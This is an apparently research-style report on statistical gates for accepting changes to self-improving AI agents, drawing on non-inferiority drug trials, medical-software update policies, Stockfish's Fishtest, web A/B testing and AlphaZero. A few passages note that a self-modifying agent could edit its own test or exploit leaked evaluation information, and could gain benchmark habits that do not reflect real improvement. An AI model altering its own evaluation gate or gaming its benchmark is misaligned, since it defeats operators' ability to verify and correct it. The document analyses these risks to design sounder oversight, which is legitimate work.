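Another comparison isolated the final test by weakening the screening so that poor candidates could get through, then running REUSE with and without the test on 10,000 evaluation examples. With the test, the gate rejected all nine useless candidates it received and made 47 correct acceptances in ten runs. Without it, REUSE made six false acceptances, the worst of which lowered accuracy by 0.56 points. The test therefore made individual changes more trustworthy, but the final gains with and without it were not significantly different.

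A few unusual runs also raised REUSE's average gain. With 2,000 examples, four REUSE runs gained between 9.67 and 10.80 points, while no run under any other gate gained more than 7.44. Without those four, REUSE's average gain would have been about 6.5 points. The larger gains could have come from a better search or a few lucky proposals.

### A running certificate of total improvement

REUSE also computes a certificate, which is a lower bound on the agent's total gain. For each accepted change, it finds a lower confidence bound on the true gain and adds it to the certificate, counting a negative bound as zero. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is an improvement and the total gain never falls below the certificate. The operator must keep the certificate from the proposer, because it reveals more about the evaluation tasks than the accept-or-reject decisions do.

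The running total is conservative because it subtracts a margin of error for each accepted change. Sun and colleagues therefore offer a second certificate, which compares the current agent with the original one and subtracts only one margin. This certificate needs its own error budget, also 0.05 in the experiment, and must account for every history that could have produced the current agent.

| Evaluation examples | Measured gain, points | Running certificate | Direct certificate |
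|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.02 | 0.92 | 3.10 |
| 10,000 | 7.19 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The figures are averages over 30 runs. Neither certificate exceeded the measured gain in any run, and the direct certificate was larger in all 60. An operator who mainly wants to know whether the final version is better than the first would learn more from the direct comparison.

### Agents with fewer tasks, and the value of fresh ones

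Covertype is an easy setting for this kind of gate. It has hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and testing a candidate on 10,000 of them takes little compute. The candidates were settings for standard classification programs, and each program had to learn only one task. An agent that rewrites its own code could adapt to a benchmark in many more ways. The theorem allows for this, but the experiment gives little evidence of how many real improvements would still pass.

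Coding benchmarks are also much smaller. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and used at most 200 tasks for its main tests. If a chain of that length tested one candidate per round with REUSE and had already accepted ten, the next candidate would need at least 66 wins without a loss, an apparent gain of 33 percentage points on 200 tasks.

Using fresh tasks each round removes the need to count histories, because no earlier decision can depend on those tasks. If the tasks are replaced only every few rounds, the count has to cover just the decisions made since the last replacement. The table applies the earlier formula to round 200, again with 8 candidates per round and 5 per cent disagreement. It assumes ten earlier acceptances and, for the middle row, that one of them came after the last replacement.

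| Use of evaluation tasks | Total tasks over 200 rounds | Smallest detectable gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same 10,000 throughout | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| New 10,000 every 20 rounds | 100,000 | 1.5 |
| New 10,000 every round | 2,000,000 | 1.3 |

Replacing the tasks every 20 rounds gives most of the benefit of replacing them every round, with a twentieth of the data. An operator with only 10,000 tasks should reuse them, because dividing them among 200 rounds would leave 50 per round. The two versions would differ on only two or three of those, which is too few to justify accepting a change.

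Fresh tasks also let the proposer learn from its failures. Once the gate has finished with a set of tasks, the operator can release the full results as development data, as long as those tasks are never used to judge another change.

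## Can changes that each pass as harmless add up to a large loss?

Most of the gates described so far accept a candidate only on evidence that it is better than the incumbent. This rule rejects some changes an operator may want, such as one that makes an agent cheaper to run without raising its score. The operator can allow such changes by using a non-inferiority test, which accepts a candidate on evidence that it is worse than the incumbent by less than a set margin, m. A long series of these acceptances can ruin an agent even if every test result is correct.

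### How the losses add up

*Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) describes the test as drug researchers use it. The null hypothesis is that the established treatment beats the new one by at least the margin. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the established treatment's advantage and accept the new treatment if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. For an agent, μ is again the true effect of a change, and the gate accepts the change if the lower confidence limit for μ is above −m.

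Suppose that the margin m is 5 percentage points and the two versions get different results on 10 per cent of tasks. A candidate with no effect then has an 80 per cent chance of passing a test at the 0.05 level with about 250 tasks, by a normal approximation. A candidate that truly loses 2.5 points passes about a third of the time. Accepting it isn't a statistical error, because the loss is within the margin.

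After T correct acceptances, the total loss can be anything up to T × m. Ten changes that each lower a score by 2.5 points would together take it from 80 to 55 per cent. An error budget does not prevent this, since it limits only the chance of accepting a loss of m or more.

The operator could instead divide a total tolerated loss among the changes. To keep the loss over 100 acceptances below 5 points, each margin would have to be 0.05 points. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so each candidate would need about 2.5 million tasks instead of 250.

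Collecting more data without narrowing the margin does not help either. If a candidate scores 2 points lower on 10,000 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for its loss runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 points. This is strong evidence that the candidate is worse, but the gate still accepts it. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) describes the same apparent paradox in medicine, where a large enough trial can show that a drug is both inferior and "non-inferior".

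Careless testing can blur the difference between two versions, which makes an improvement harder to prove but a loss easier to miss. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of a false claim of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. Similarly, if a change that lowers an agent's score by 6 points fails to load on a fifth of the test tasks, the drop appears to be 4.8 points, which is within a 5-point margin.

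### Bio-creep in drug trials

Bio-creep is a gradual decline through a series of replacements, each accepted as not much worse than the last. The term was used in a dispute over how much less effective a new antibiotic could be than an existing one. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published margins that depended on the expected cure rate, from 10 percentage points for the most effective drugs to 20 for the least. By 2002 it was generally asking for 10 points. *The United States Food and Drug Administration and the End of Antibiotics* (Shlaes and Moellering, 2002) attributes the change to the FDA's concern about "biocreep", in which each slightly inferior drug becomes the comparator for the next until new drugs are hardly better than a placebo.

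They doubted that this was more than a theoretical danger for serious infections, because companies had tested the latest drugs against older standard ones. The narrower margin also required larger trials. D'Agostino and colleagues calculate that, at a cure rate of 70 per cent, reducing the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900.

Fleming gives an example of how the decline could have happened. Researchers compared a second-generation antifungal treatment with the original, and both succeeded in 49 per cent of patients. They then compared a third drug, voriconazole, with the second. Voriconazole succeeded in 23.7 per cent of patients and the second drug in 30.1 per cent, with a confidence interval for the loss from 0.1 to 12 percentage points. Both rates were lower than in the first comparison, partly because the definition of success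 had changed. An FDA advisory committee found the evidence of efficacy inadequate, but voriconazole would have passed a test that allowed a loss of up to 15 points. A fourth drug could then have passed if it was only slightly worse than voriconazole.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) found in simulations that such a decline was rare unless a drug's effect changed from one trial to the next, for example because fewer of the later patients could benefit from it. Each simulated series had one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. New drugs had to retain half of the comparator's effect, and in the basic set-up a new drug became the next comparator only if its estimated effect was larger than the comparator's.

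### Six policies for updating medical software

Software can go through these replacements much faster than medicine can. The FDA traditionally required a new review for each change to a medical prediction program, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers make changes under a protocol approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how an automatic protocol might work. At each time step, the developer proposes a new model, which may be worse, and the protocol tests the pending proposals on newly collected patient data.

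A new model is "acceptable" relative to an old one if it loses no more than a margin ε on any measure and is truly better on at least one. In the simulations, the measures were sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. The margin was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for both. With only one measure, every acceptable change would be an improvement, but with two or more, a developer can repeatedly accept a small loss on one in exchange for a gain on another.

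Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- Blind approves every proposal.
- Fixed keeps the original model.
- Reset tests each proposal against the latest approved model at a level of 0.05.
- Baseline tests each proposal against the original model at a level of 0.05.
- BAC tests each proposal against every model approved so far and limits the number of bad approvals.
- BABR uses the same approval tests, but limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements.

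Here a "bad approval" is the approval of a model that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved model. A false acceptance is defined only against the incumbent, so a change can be correctly accepted and still be a bad approval because it is unacceptable compared with a much older version.

BAC, short for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps at or below 0.2. It works as follows:

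1. For each proposal, the policy chooses a level a and lists the approved models from oldest to newest. It adds any waiting models that it might approve in the meantime.
2. It tests the proposal against each model in that order, always at the full level a, and stops at the first failure.
3. Suppose the proposal is unacceptable relative to one or more models on the list. To be approved, it must wrongly pass the test against the earliest of these, which has a probability of at most a. The whole series of tests therefore has an error probability of at most a, however long the list is.
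4. By the union bound, the expected number of bad approvals in a window is at most the sum of the levels of the proposals whose tests end in it. The policy keeps this sum at or below 0.2.

The policy avoids alpha-death because it can reuse a test's level once that test leaves the window. If it divides the 0.2 equally, each proposal gets a level of about 0.013. But the guarantee covers only one window at a time, and over 200 steps the policy would allow up to about 2.7 bad approvals on average. An endless window would give a guarantee for the whole chain, but later tests would have very low power.

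BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", earns error budget in a similar way to alpha-investing. An approved model becomes the new benchmark if it also passes a test of superiority over the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. BABR keeps two error rates at or below 0.2. The first is the average number of bad approvals in a window, divided by one plus the average number of new benchmarks. The second has the same denominator but counts bad benchmarks instead of bad approvals. Each new benchmark increases the denominator, which allows later tests to use higher significance levels.

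Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could collect approvals without making any progress. Two models can each be acceptable relative to the other, for instance if one has slightly higher sensitivity and the other slightly higher specificity. If approvals counted, the developer could earn budget by switching back and forth between them.

### How two measures can both decline

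In one simulation, each proposal was worse than the current model by half a margin on one measure and better by a quarter of a margin on the other. The measure that lost alternated. With a margin of 5 points and a starting value of 80 per cent for both measures, the pattern is:

| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
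| 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% |
| 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% |
| 8 | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| 16 | 70.00% | 70.00% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the model just before it, because it loses 2.5 points on one measure but gains 1.25 on the other. The two measures switch roles with each update, so every two updates lower both by 1.25 points. A test against the original model would reject the second update, because by then the model is worse on both measures.

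A self-improving agent could follow the same path with two benchmarks, or with accuracy and speed, without intending any harm. A language model that reads the latest failures may keep raising whichever score has just dropped and lower the other each time.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran this simulation 50 times for 200 steps. The table gives averages, and its count of approved models includes the original. "Bad approvals" is the highest average number of bad approvals in any window. BAC was meant to keep this number at or below 0.2. They left out Blind, which would have ended with a useless model.

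| Policy | Approved models | Bad approvals | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 0 | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 1.18 | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 0.06 | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 0 | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 0 | 78.2% | 77.7% |

Reset lost about 7 points on both measures. Both ratios that BABR limits to 0.2 reached 0.54 under Reset. The policies that compared proposals with older models usually approved one update and then stopped.

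In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps, up to step 100.

| Policy | Approved models | Bad approvals | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 0 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Blind | 99.0 | 15.00 | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Reset | 3.7 | 0.02 | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 43.4 | 6.30 | 74.9% | 74.9% |
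| BAC | 2.9 | 0 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 2.9 | 0 | 79.9% | 79.9% |

When the decline was sudden, Baseline did badly and Reset did best. Once the models had improved well beyond the original, Baseline accepted almost any decline that left them still better than where they started. Reset rejected most of the declines because they were clear losses compared with its latest model, rather than small trades. Comparing a change with the latest model is therefore a weak defence against slow decline but a good one against sudden decline.

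In two further simulations, the stricter policies delayed good updates but eventually reached nearly the same performance as Blind. When the developer retrained a model on a growing set of data, every policy except Fixed ended between 95 and 96 per cent on both measures, but sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 92.2 per cent under Blind, 84.0 under Reset and 82.5 under both BAC and BABR. When each proposal was 4 points better than the current model, the final scores were again nearly equal, and average sensitivity was 79.0 per cent under Blind, 77.1 under Reset, 75.7 under BABR and 75.3 under BAC.

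An average of 0.02 bad approvals across 50 runs means one bad approval in total, so the simulations cannot distinguish among very low error rates. They do show a large difference between Reset and the other policies under slow decline. They do not measure how often real proposals follow that pattern, because the developer in that simulation submitted only proposals that did.

### Which earlier version should a candidate face?

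The choice of comparator sets a limit on how far a chain can fall. Take an agent with a single score and a margin of 5 points. The original scored 50 per cent, the best version so far 70, and the incumbent 68. The latest version that the gate proved to be an improvement scored 66. If the gate makes no errors and requires only that a candidate lose less than the margin, the score can fall almost to these values:

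| Comparator | After one more acceptance | After ten more acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 63% | 18% |
| Original | 45% | 45% |
| Every earlier approved version | 65% | 65% |
| Latest proven improvement | 61% | 61% |

TRUST, whose ten-point tolerance is a margin of this kind, compares each candidate with the incumbent and so has no fixed limit.

The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with a fixed original. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends one consistent, high-quality comparator for all the new drugs in a trial network. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether each new drug is still about as good as the standard one. But an agent is supposed to improve, and comparing it only with the original lets it lose everything it has gained since, which in the example means a single change could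 remove 23 points.

The original version can also become useless as a standard for comparison. Fleming describes a new antibiotic tested against vancomycin in patients whose bacteria resist vancomycin. The two drugs might appear equally effective because neither works. Similarly, an agent's original version might fail nearly all the tasks the agent faces two years later, and almost any candidate would then pass a comparison with it.

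Comparing each candidate with every earlier version protects past gains, and a mistaken approval does not lower the standard, because the older and better versions remain in the comparison. But after 100 approvals, a candidate may have to be compared with 100 old versions on fresh tasks, and the operator must keep all of them working. Every extra comparison is also another chance to reject a good candidate. If one old version was exceptionally strong on one measure, all later versions must stay within a margin of that strength, even if giving up more of it would allow much larger gains elsewhere.

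D'Agostino and colleagues consider bio-creep easy to prevent by always using the best available treatment as the comparator. But it is hard to know which is best, because the version with the highest measured score may have scored well by luck. Moving the comparator only after a proven improvement guards against this, but leaves smaller gains unprotected. In the example, the agent could fall from 70 to 61 per cent because the best version was never proven better than the comparator at 66. A false proof does more damage, because if a version at 55 per cent is wrongly accepted as an improvement, the next candidate may fall almost to 50. BABR reduces this danger by limiting bad benchmarks and continuing to test proposals against every approved model.

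### An agent that accepts changes on non-regression

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model edit the instructions, tools and control rules around itself. They test each edited version against the current one on two sets of tasks, and the model sees the failures from only one set. An edited version passes if it solves at least as many tasks as the current one on both sets and more on at least one.

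This rule rejects any edit with a measured loss, but it can accept edits that cause true losses because the measurements are noisy. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, the two sets had 43 and 21 tasks, with two attempts at each. Suppose one attempt in five changes between success and failure by chance, independently of the others. An edit with no effect then passes about 30 per cent of the time, and an edit that truly loses 2 points on both sets passes about 16 per cent of the time. Each accepted edit changes the incumbent that the next candidate has to match, so these losses can accumulate.

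If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them. The published algorithm adopts the merged version without first testing it as a candidate, so it could miss interference between edits that are harmless separately. The next round would measure the merged version, but only after it had become the incumbent.

Across three models and three benchmarks, all nine final agents scored higher than the originals on both sets, with overall gains from 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points. The largest gains are far too big to be noise, but the smallest are uncertain. One model's score on the hidden software-repair tasks rose from 48.5 to 50.0 per cent, which is one extra success in 66 attempts. The gate had also used the hidden tasks to choose the edits, so they were no longer an independent test. Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger gates for changes with more serious consequences.

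### When the tasks change over time

All of these comparisons assume that the ranking of two versions stays the same. Feng and colleagues tested BAC in simulations where performance rose and fell over time. BAC kept its error rate low when every proposal remained unacceptable, but when the ranking kept changing, it approved models that looked better only at certain moments. Over the whole run, its models averaged 68.7 per cent on both measures, compared with about 71 per cent for a policy that never changed the original.

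*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for approving updates when the data change over time. The method tries many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent data. It can combine the predictions of several models instead of choosing one, or decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. For an agent, declining could mean handing a task to a person.

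Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, and the guarantee is that the average loss over the whole period is at most the loss assigned to declining plus a margin. If declining has a loss of 0.20 and the margin is 0.05, the average loss cannot exceed 0.25, even if the developer's proposals are poor. The proof assumes that the population changes only by a limited amount from one step to the next, and the method needs correct answers for the patients in each new batch of data. The guarantee does not ensure that any particular update is an improvement.

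### One test of the final version against the first

An operator can check for accumulated loss directly by comparing the final version with the first on fresh tasks. If the operator plans one such test and fixes the final version before drawing the tasks, the test keeps its stated significance level without any correction. This holds however many tests the chain involved and however the candidates depended on one another, because neither affects the new tasks.

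Suppose that, on 2,000 fresh tasks, the final version solves 500 that the first version fails, and the first solves 200 that the final version fails. The measured gain is 15 percentage points, with a lower 95 per cent confidence limit of about 13. The test is sensitive because it measures the combined effect of all the changes, and a large gain takes far fewer tasks to detect than a small one. REUSE's direct certificate makes the same comparison on reused tasks, so it has to account for the history of the chain.

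The exemption covers only one test. An operator who repeats the test during the run, or uses the fresh tasks to choose among several final versions, needs an error budget again.

Passing the test also doesn't show how the agent reached its final score. An agent that rose from 50 to 80 per cent and then declined to 65 would pass easily. To detect the decline, the operator could plan further comparisons with saved versions from the middle of the chain. BAC's stopping rule lets each comparison use the full significance level, as long as the operator fixes the order beforehand and stops at the first failure.

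The test cannot show which changes helped, and it covers only what the score measures. It can easily miss a rare fault, and it comes too late to prevent any harm that earlier versions did while in use.

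## How have long chains of tested changes fared in engineering?

The developers of the chess program Stockfish play each major release against the one before. They test thousands of small changes between releases, so these matches measure the combined effect of a long chain of accept-or-reject decisions. Large web companies test changes on their users at a similar pace. The game-playing program AlphaZero, by contrast, went through a long series of updates with no gate to accept or reject them.

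### How Stockfish tests a change

Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, to the chess program Stockfish. A public system, Fishtest, then plays the patched program against the current one on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, requires an ordinary patch to pass two tests. Each side has 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move in the first test, and six times as long in the second. The maintainers then review the code and may still reject it.

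Both are sequential probability ratio tests. They compare two hypotheses about a patch's effect on playing strength, which chess players measure in Elo points. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. The test works as follows:

1. The developers fix a lower and an upper value for the patch's true gain.
2. The two versions play games in pairs, and Fishtest records the result of each pair.
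3. Fishtest calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the gain were the upper value than if it were the lower one. The natural logarithm of this number is the log-likelihood ratio.
4. The patch passes when the ratio reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. Until then the games continue.

The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's values for improvements as 0 and 2 in the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 in the long one. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a May 2026 patch that passed with these values and the same limits of ±2.94.

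The limit comes from Fishtest's chosen error rates, which are a 5 per cent chance of passing a patch at the lower value and a 5 per cent chance of failing one at the upper value. Dividing 0.95 by 0.05 gives 19, and the limit is the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.94. Any series of games that ends in a pass is therefore at least 19 times as probable at the upper value as at the lower. A patch at the upper value passes about 95 per cent of the time, so a patch at the lower value passes at most about 5 per cent of the time. PACE's wealth works on the same principle, with a threshold of 20.

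Fishtest's error rates are approximate because it estimates some quantities, such as how much results vary, from the games themselves. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the approximation becomes exact only as the error rates approach zero. *Fishtest Mathematics* also explains that the bounds are in "normalized Elo", which adjusts for the variation in results so that a test's expected length depends only on the bounds.

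Stopping early mainly reduces the number of games. By a normal approximation, a fixed-length test with these bounds and error rates would need about 330,000 games. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average when the true gain equals either bound, and far fewer when a patch is clearly good or bad. A forum thread titled *Stockfish* reproduces the record of an ordinary improvement from May 2025. The patch passed the short test after 31,648 games, with 8,358 wins and 8,050 losses, and the long test after 177,720 games, with 45,524 wins and 44,920 losses. In the long test, one normalized point equaled about half an ordinary Elo point.

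### Easier terms for simpler code

Patches that remove code are tested for non-inferiority, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 at both speeds. One such patch, in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026), removed a limit from a formula. It passed the short test after 364,768 games, despite having 94,115 wins and 94,250 losses. It then passed the long test with 88 more wins than losses.

The table gives the chance of passing both tests if the log-likelihood ratio follows a random walk and a patch has the same effect at both speeds.

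| True effect, normalized points | Tested as an improvement | Tested as a simplification |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0002% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0.003% | 46% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
| 1 | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 77% | over 99.9% |

Requiring two passes makes the gate much stricter than its nominal level. A patch with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of passing the short test and about a 1.2 per cent chance of passing the long one, where an effect of zero is below the lower bound. But the gate also rejects most patches worth one point.

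Simplifications also let the developers correct old mistakes. If useless code was accepted by luck, a later patch that removes it has an 81 per cent chance of passing. Most of the gates for self-improving agents described so far have no routine for simplification, so an unnecessary instruction can stay in an agent indefinitely.

### How many errors the tests allow, and how much Stockfish gained

For version 15, the Stockfish developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers' machines played roughly a billion games in a year, or about 77,000 per change.

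If all 13,000 had been proposed improvements with no effect, and today's bounds had applied, about eight would have passed both tests, equal to 4 per cent of the 200 changes kept. The chance of at least one false acceptance would have been over 99.9 per cent, so this chain would almost certainly have failed the familywise standard.

Patches that lose a lot of strength hardly ever pass, and those that lose very little do little damage. The expected damage is greatest when each patch loses about 0.17 normalized points. If all 13,000 patches were that harmful, about three would pass, and together they would reduce strength by about a quarter of an ordinary Elo point. By comparison, version 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than version 14.

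Simplifications are the weaker part of the system, since a hundred accepted patches that each lost half a normalized point would cost about 25 Elo points, a case of bio-creep. Matches between releases limit how long a net decline could go unnoticed. The developers have reported these gains:

| Comparison | Gain, Elo points |
|---|---|
| Version 14 over version 7 | at least 400 |
| Version 15 over version 14 | 36 |
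| Version 17 over version 16 | up to 46 |
| Version 18 over version 17 | up to 46 |
| Version 19 over version 18 | up to 44 |

The Stockfish developers say the engine gained about 80 points a year over the five years before version 14. They say version 19, released in September 2026, wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against version 18. Gains marked "up to" depend on the playing conditions, so the rows do not add up to an exact total. Some of the progress came from new neural networks for judging positions rather than from small edits, though new networks go through the same two tests.

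The matches are precise enough to detect a small overall change. A forum thread, *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, lists two results from late 2025, 44.76 and 40.45 points, each plus or minus 1.3. But the matches measure only the net change, so a large gain from improvements could hide a loss from simplifications.

### Few ideas succeed on the web

An A/B test shows one version of a web page or service to a random group of users and another version to a second group. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, report that the larger companies start testing more than 100 versions every working day. Most tested ideas fail. In *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, the software company GrowthBook gives previously published success rates, including 33 per cent at Microsoft and 15 per cent at its search engine Bing.

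Kohavi and colleagues use such rates to estimate the "false positive risk", the share of statistically significant improvements that are not real. They assume a power of 80 per cent. The usual significance level is 0.05, but only half of that applies to improvements, because the other half covers apparent losses. The base-rate formula then gives these results:

| Ideas that truly help | Significant improvements that are false |
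|---|---|
| 33% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 22% |

A company that ran 100 tests per working day would run about 25,000 a year. With a success rate of 15 per cent, it would find about 3,000 real improvements and accept about 530 false ones. It could keep doing this for years if the false ones did little harm, but it could not claim that every change had helped.

Kohavi and colleagues offer these figures only as rough estimates, because the true success rates are unknown and companies count successes in different ways. The formula also treats every failed idea as having no effect. If many are harmful, fewer will pass the test, and false acceptances will make up a smaller share of the accepted changes.

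Low power can do more damage than a low success rate. In one published test, 3 of 82 visitors to a web page responded as the company wanted, compared with 12 of 75 who saw a new design, an apparent improvement of 337 per cent (p = 0.009). Kohavi and colleagues had never seen a gain near that size in the tens of thousands of tests they had taken part in. They estimated that the test had about 3 per cent power to detect a realistic effect. At that power, even with a success rate of 33 per cent, 63 per cent of significant results would be false. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent would require a p-value below 0.0016.

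A stricter significance level is practical when there are enough users. At a success rate of 15 per cent, lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.005 would reduce the share of acceptances that are false from 15 per cent to under 2 per cent. Keeping the same power would take about 70 per cent more users per test.

Even very large tests can be too small to show how a change affects some goals. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. They could detect changes of 0.3 to 2.2 per cent in the measures chosen for them, but lacked the statistical power to judge effects on revenue per user or the share of visitors who buy something. A company in this position has to judge changes by a substitute such as clicks, so it may accept a change that increases clicks but does not increase revenue.

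### Why the gains do not add up

Adding up the measured gains of accepted changes usually overstates their joint effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), it arises when a company uses the same experiments to choose changes and to measure their effects. The bias grows with the noise and the strictness of the acceptance threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

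Suppose a change passes if its measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Changes that pass despite having no effect show an average gain of 2.3 standard errors. Those that pass with a true gain of one standard error appear, on average, two and a half times as good as they are. With a true gain of four standard errors, the exaggeration is only about 1 per cent. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false acceptances but makes the measured size of small gains less trustworthy.

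Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, address this bias in the total effect of launched features. *Overcoming the winner’s curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that it can also distort how a company divides resources among its teams, because teams get credit for noise. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what past experiments would lead one to expect. If true effects average zero with variance σ², and the measurement error has variance τ², the best estimate is

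measured gain × σ² / (σ² + τ²).

When the true effects and the measurement noise have equal variance, on average half of each measured gain is noise. Ten accepted changes that each appear to add 1 per cent would together add about 5 per cent. With four times as many users per test, the estimate would be 8 per cent. *Overcoming the winner's curse* proves that the corrected total is unbiased even when only accepted changes are counted, provided the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are right.

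That correction does not account for overlap between changes. If two changes each help users find the same button, the second adds little once the first is in place. To measure the joint effect, a company can withhold all the changes from a random group of users and compare them with the rest, much as the Stockfish developers play a new release against an old one.

Stockfish's figures show how much the sum of separately measured gains can differ from the gain measured in a match. At the present bounds, an improvement must have a measured gain above 1.5 normalized points, or about 0.7 ordinary points, to pass the long test. If all 200 changes in version 15 had been improvements with measured gains that large, the gains would have added up to more than 140 points, but the match showed a gain of 36. Simplifications, which need not add any strength, may explain much of the difference. Overlap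 between changes and the winner's curse probably explain some of the rest.

### AlphaZero dropped the gate

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After each round of training, it evaluated the new neural network, and only the best player so far generated the next games. Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, did not have this evaluation step. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero continually updated a single network and always used the latest version to generate games.

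The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero nevertheless beat its gated predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go, Stockfish at chess, and Elmo, a leading program, at shogi.

The training method may explain why it could manage without a gate. The network predicts who will win and which moves are promising. A search then looks ahead from each position, and the network is trained to match the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. If an update makes the network misjudge a type of position, later games contain evidence of the mistake, and further training can correct it. Since no single update is permanent, the usual idea of a false acceptance hardly applies.

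AlphaZero was not a controlled test of gating, because it also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways, including how it treated rotated and reflected board positions. Its final strength also does not show that each update helped. Stockfish, a gated chain, made good progress in the same period. Its developers estimated that version 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten two years earlier.

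### What a self-modifying agent may lack

Winning games is what a chess program is for, so playing games tests it directly, and each game takes little computing. With 77,000 games, the standard error of a Stockfish patch's score is about 0.09 percentage points. If a modified agent is tested on 200 tasks and its result differs from the current version's on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 2.2 points, about 25 times as large. Each task also takes far more computing than a ten-second game.

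It is harder to find a score that reliably tracks improvement in general work. A chess program can win more games only by playing better chess under the test conditions, but an agent can raise its score on a coding benchmark by learning habits that help only on those tasks. The web companies' situation is closer to the agent's, since their data is plentiful but often measures clicks when they care about revenue.

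In all three cases, the system being tested also had no control over how it was evaluated. A Stockfish patch changes the chess program but not Fishtest. Stockfish's developers also use a statistical check to find volunteers' machines whose results differ too much from the others. AlphaZero's training changed the network's parameters but could not change the rules that decide who has won. Wu and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that the system cannot change its own test, but an agent that can edit its own files may be able to do so unless the operator keeps the gate somewhere the agent cannot write to.

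The changes were also easy to reverse. A developer can take a bad patch out of Stockfish, and a company can switch off a feature that loses customers. Going back to an old version of an agent restores its code, but it does not recall emails the agent has sent, recover data it has deleted, or remove its influence from later versions of other systems it has helped to train.

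## Does one false acceptance ruin the chain?

A web company can do well despite accepting hundreds of useless changes a year, but an agent that wrongly accepts a change to its backup routine might permanently lose data that day. An error rate counts these mistakes equally, but the danger to a chain also depends on how much damage each one does and whether anyone can undo it.

### When gains outweigh losses

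Suppose that true improvements raise the score by g on average, false acceptances lower it by l on average, and a share q of acceptances is false. The average change per acceptance is then (1 − q)g − ql, which is positive when

q < g/(g + l).

If q is 0.2, the chain rises on average as long as the average loss is less than four times the average gain.

The average loss includes false acceptances that have no effect. If only one false acceptance in ten does harm, each harmful one could lose almost 40 times the average gain and the chain would still rise on average. But rare large losses can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose that each improvement adds half a point, and that one false acceptance in 20 loses 50 points while the rest have no effect. With q at 0.2, 100 acceptances contain on average 80 improvements, which add 40 points, and one large loss, which takes away 50, so the chain falls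 on average. Yet 61 per cent of such chains would get through their first 50 acceptances without a large loss and gain about 20 points, so an operator watching one of them would probably think it was going well.

The condition also assumes that the chain can continue after a loss. If one acceptance in 1,000 destroys the agent, the chain lasts 1,000 acceptances on average, however large the gains are.

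Testing average performance does not rule out catastrophic losses, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not bound them. If tasks are scored pass or fail, a change that solves 5 per cent more tasks but erases a disk on one task in 10,000 is a true improvement, because each erased disk counts as only one failed task.

### Matching the error rate to the harm

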